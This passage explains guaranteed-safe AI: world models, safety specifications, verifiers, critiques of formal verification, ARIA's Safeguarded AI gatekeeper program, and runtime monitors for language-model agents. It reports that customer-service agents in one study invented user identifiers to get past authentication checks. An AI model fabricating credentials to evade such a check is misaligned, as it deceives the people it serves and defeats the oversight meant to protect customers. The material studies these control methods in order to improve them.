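*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that make the model of the world, on which every proof depends, an explicit part of the guarantee. These methods have three components. A world model mathematically describes how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box, just as VAL can check a plan without information about how the planner found it.

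They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
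| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognize some concepts | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 8: a search with a known limit on what it hasn't covered | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

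By these definitions, the proof about the robot's gripper reaches verifier level 10, but its specification is at level 3. An airline policy that a language model reads is at level 2. The banana planner's test for "near", which a model writes in Python, is closest to level 4. Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to reach at least level 8, but a high verifier level can't make up for a poor world model.

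They do show how to allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan that is proved safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1%, the formula gives 93% for the seven-action plan. This figure falls as plans get longer, just as the chance of an error-free plan does. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, and a proof inside the model can't do that.

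People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. With such a cautious model, it can still be possible to guarantee that the robot never takes a forbidden action, but impossible to guarantee that it completes its task. Suppose the file allows a guest to move any cup standing in a room, at any time. The robot still never holds two cups, but no plan can guarantee that both cups end up in the hall, because the guest could always carry one back.

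Household robots are one of their own examples. They list the tasks, the requirement that no human comes to harm, and a world model that covers different home layouts and the robot's constraints. They describe all of this in English, so the hard work of translating it into mathematics remains.

### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can get a comparable guarantee about a machine in the physical world. The main example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. By these figures,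 eliminating every software fault would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson's other objections concern how far this could improve:

- The most worrying threats are too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.
- Even a perfect model needs detailed data about the starting situation. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
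- AI will help with proofs sooner than it helps with models and specifications, and help with those may come too late.
- A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one it describes.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

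Defenders reply that these critics attack a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can contain probabilities, so the method doesn't require a failure rate of zero. A reader who commented on Dickson's essay objected to its DNA example. Proving any DNA sequence harmless might require simulating whole human bodies, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the much narrower goal of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. A designer can specify this limit without defining harm in general.

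Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. The first reply is right, and it applies equally to an agent that plans from sentences. The second is weaker because it shows only that some system could predict the world well. A guarantee also needs a model that people have good reason to trust, and an AI's internal predictions might be impossible to audit.

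The argument over human psychology is less settled. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents the approach as a way to handle AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could write a model that includes everything a person might do under such influence, or a specification that rules the influence out. As with the guest who can always move a cup, a model that allows for every reaction is easy to write but may leave almost nothing to prove.

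Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismisses such models as unrealistic and says that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This treats a conditional guarantee as unconditional. A proof shows that the plan works if the model is right, and monitoring gives evidence about whether it is, so a robot that finds the hall door closed should stop relying on the proof.

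Dickson is convincing about physical outcomes, and the defenders are convincing about narrow specifications and explicit assumptions. They disagree less than they seem to, since both sides expect formal methods to work best where the model is nearly exact. This is mostly in software, because a program is already a system of symbols, though the hardware can still fail or come under attack.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

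The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. When it began in 2024, the program aimed to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

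ARIA's plans have changed a lot since then. It had intended to pay for a dedicated team to develop the machine learning this would need. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed because, as Dalrymple explained in an interview published by ARIA (2025), ordinary AI progress would probably supply many of those capabilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the new director, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into software tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

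The program's applications have also moved toward software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes £22 million in funding for eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as supply chains, but the first round will run to completion. The whole program ends in 2027.

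ARIA's stated reasons for starting with software are the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better cybersecurity, not the critics' objections, and physical systems remain among its later ambitions. Starting with software also has a good precedent. Ammann cites an American military research program in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. That is impressive evidence about the software's security, though it doesn't prove that the helicopter will fly safely.

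Ammann also takes several of Dickson's concerns seriously. As AI gets better at finding proofs, people will need to spend most of their effort checking specifications and assumptions. Anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question, and Ammann treats how to establish this as an open problem. Ammann's plan includes monitoring to test whether new observations fit the mathematical model.

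### What verifiers check in practice

Most verifiers for language-model agents have much smaller ambitions. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that they mostly check the order of actions and the safe use of tools. Fewer protect personal data in the agent's memory. A typical rule in temporal logic is

G(access → authenticated)

where G means "always", so the agent may access data only while it is authenticated. Rules like this suit formal checking because they concern the agent's own actions, which ordinary software can record exactly. A program that reads a log of tool calls doesn't have the 99% problem of a robot with a camera.

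The Agent-C system stops a model from generating a tool call that would break an ordering rule and has it produce a permitted one instead. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The same kind of rule can fail when a symbol has to match something outside the log. In a study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they invented user identifiers to get past authentication. An invented identifier can look valid even though no customer has it. Dantas and colleagues suggest checking every identifier against a list of real ones, but none of their seven systems fully addresses the problem. They rate the certainty of the evidence for these figures as very low because it comes from one study that used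 two fairly small models.

They also warn that a certificate can make people expect more safety than it provides, because it covers only the properties in the specification. An agent can authenticate, use only permitted tools, protect private data and still give a customer terrible advice.

### Harm, consent and rules in plain English

Harm is hard to specify because people disagree about borderline cases and because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's plan includes limits on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, much like the harm threshold in Scientist AI, but such limits still require a definition of the harmful outcome.

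Designers often use a measurable substitute. For example, a rule might limit the robot's speed and grip force near people. A program can check this rule, but the rule would let the robot hand a child a cup of boiling tea as long as it did so slowly and gently. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a substitute can work well in ordinary situations and fail once a system starts to optimize for it. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A planner that searches thousands of plans for the fastest one allowed may find a plan that the rule's author didn't think of.

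Part of consent is easy to formalize. If a robot must ask before it takes a guest's cup, a program can check that the robot asked and the guest answered "yes" before the pickup. It can't determine from these facts whether the guest understood the question, felt free to refuse, meant a different cup or later changed their mind without saying so. More predicates could describe some of these cases, but each would need its own detector, and the important evidence might be a hesitant tone of voice.

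A language model can at least consider such evidence. Given the rule "Don't take a cup from a guest who seems unsure", it can use the conversation, the guest's expression and the fact that the cup is still full, without a designer having to list these signs in advance. But nobody can prove that the model will apply the rule correctly. Dantas and colleagues make the same point about Constitutional AI, which trains a model on principles in ordinary language. The principles can conflict, and there is no formal procedure for showing that the model follows any of them.

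A test can still give an error rate. In one study, language models that judged plans for robots and similar agents found up to 90% of the faults. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a robot's actions would violate a guest's wishes and that a judge catches 90% of these. Over 199 actions, the chance of at least one violation falls from about 18% to 2%. This improvement holds only if real cases resemble the test cases. In the protein study, strong judges caught nearly all the deliberate faults, but judges overall missed most of the real errors. A judge may also miss the same faults as the model that wrote the plan, and a guest could learn what to say to fool the judge.

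As with the clean cups, the designer can limit the loss by giving the model one predicate to decide instead of the whole rule:

G(take-cup → judged-willing)

On the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues, this moves the specification from level 2 to roughly level 4. A program can now guarantee that the robot never takes a guest's cup without a recorded judgment that the guest was willing. The predicate is named `judged-willing`, following McDermott's advice, because `willing` would overstate what has been proved. Measuring how often the judgment is right still requires asking the guests.
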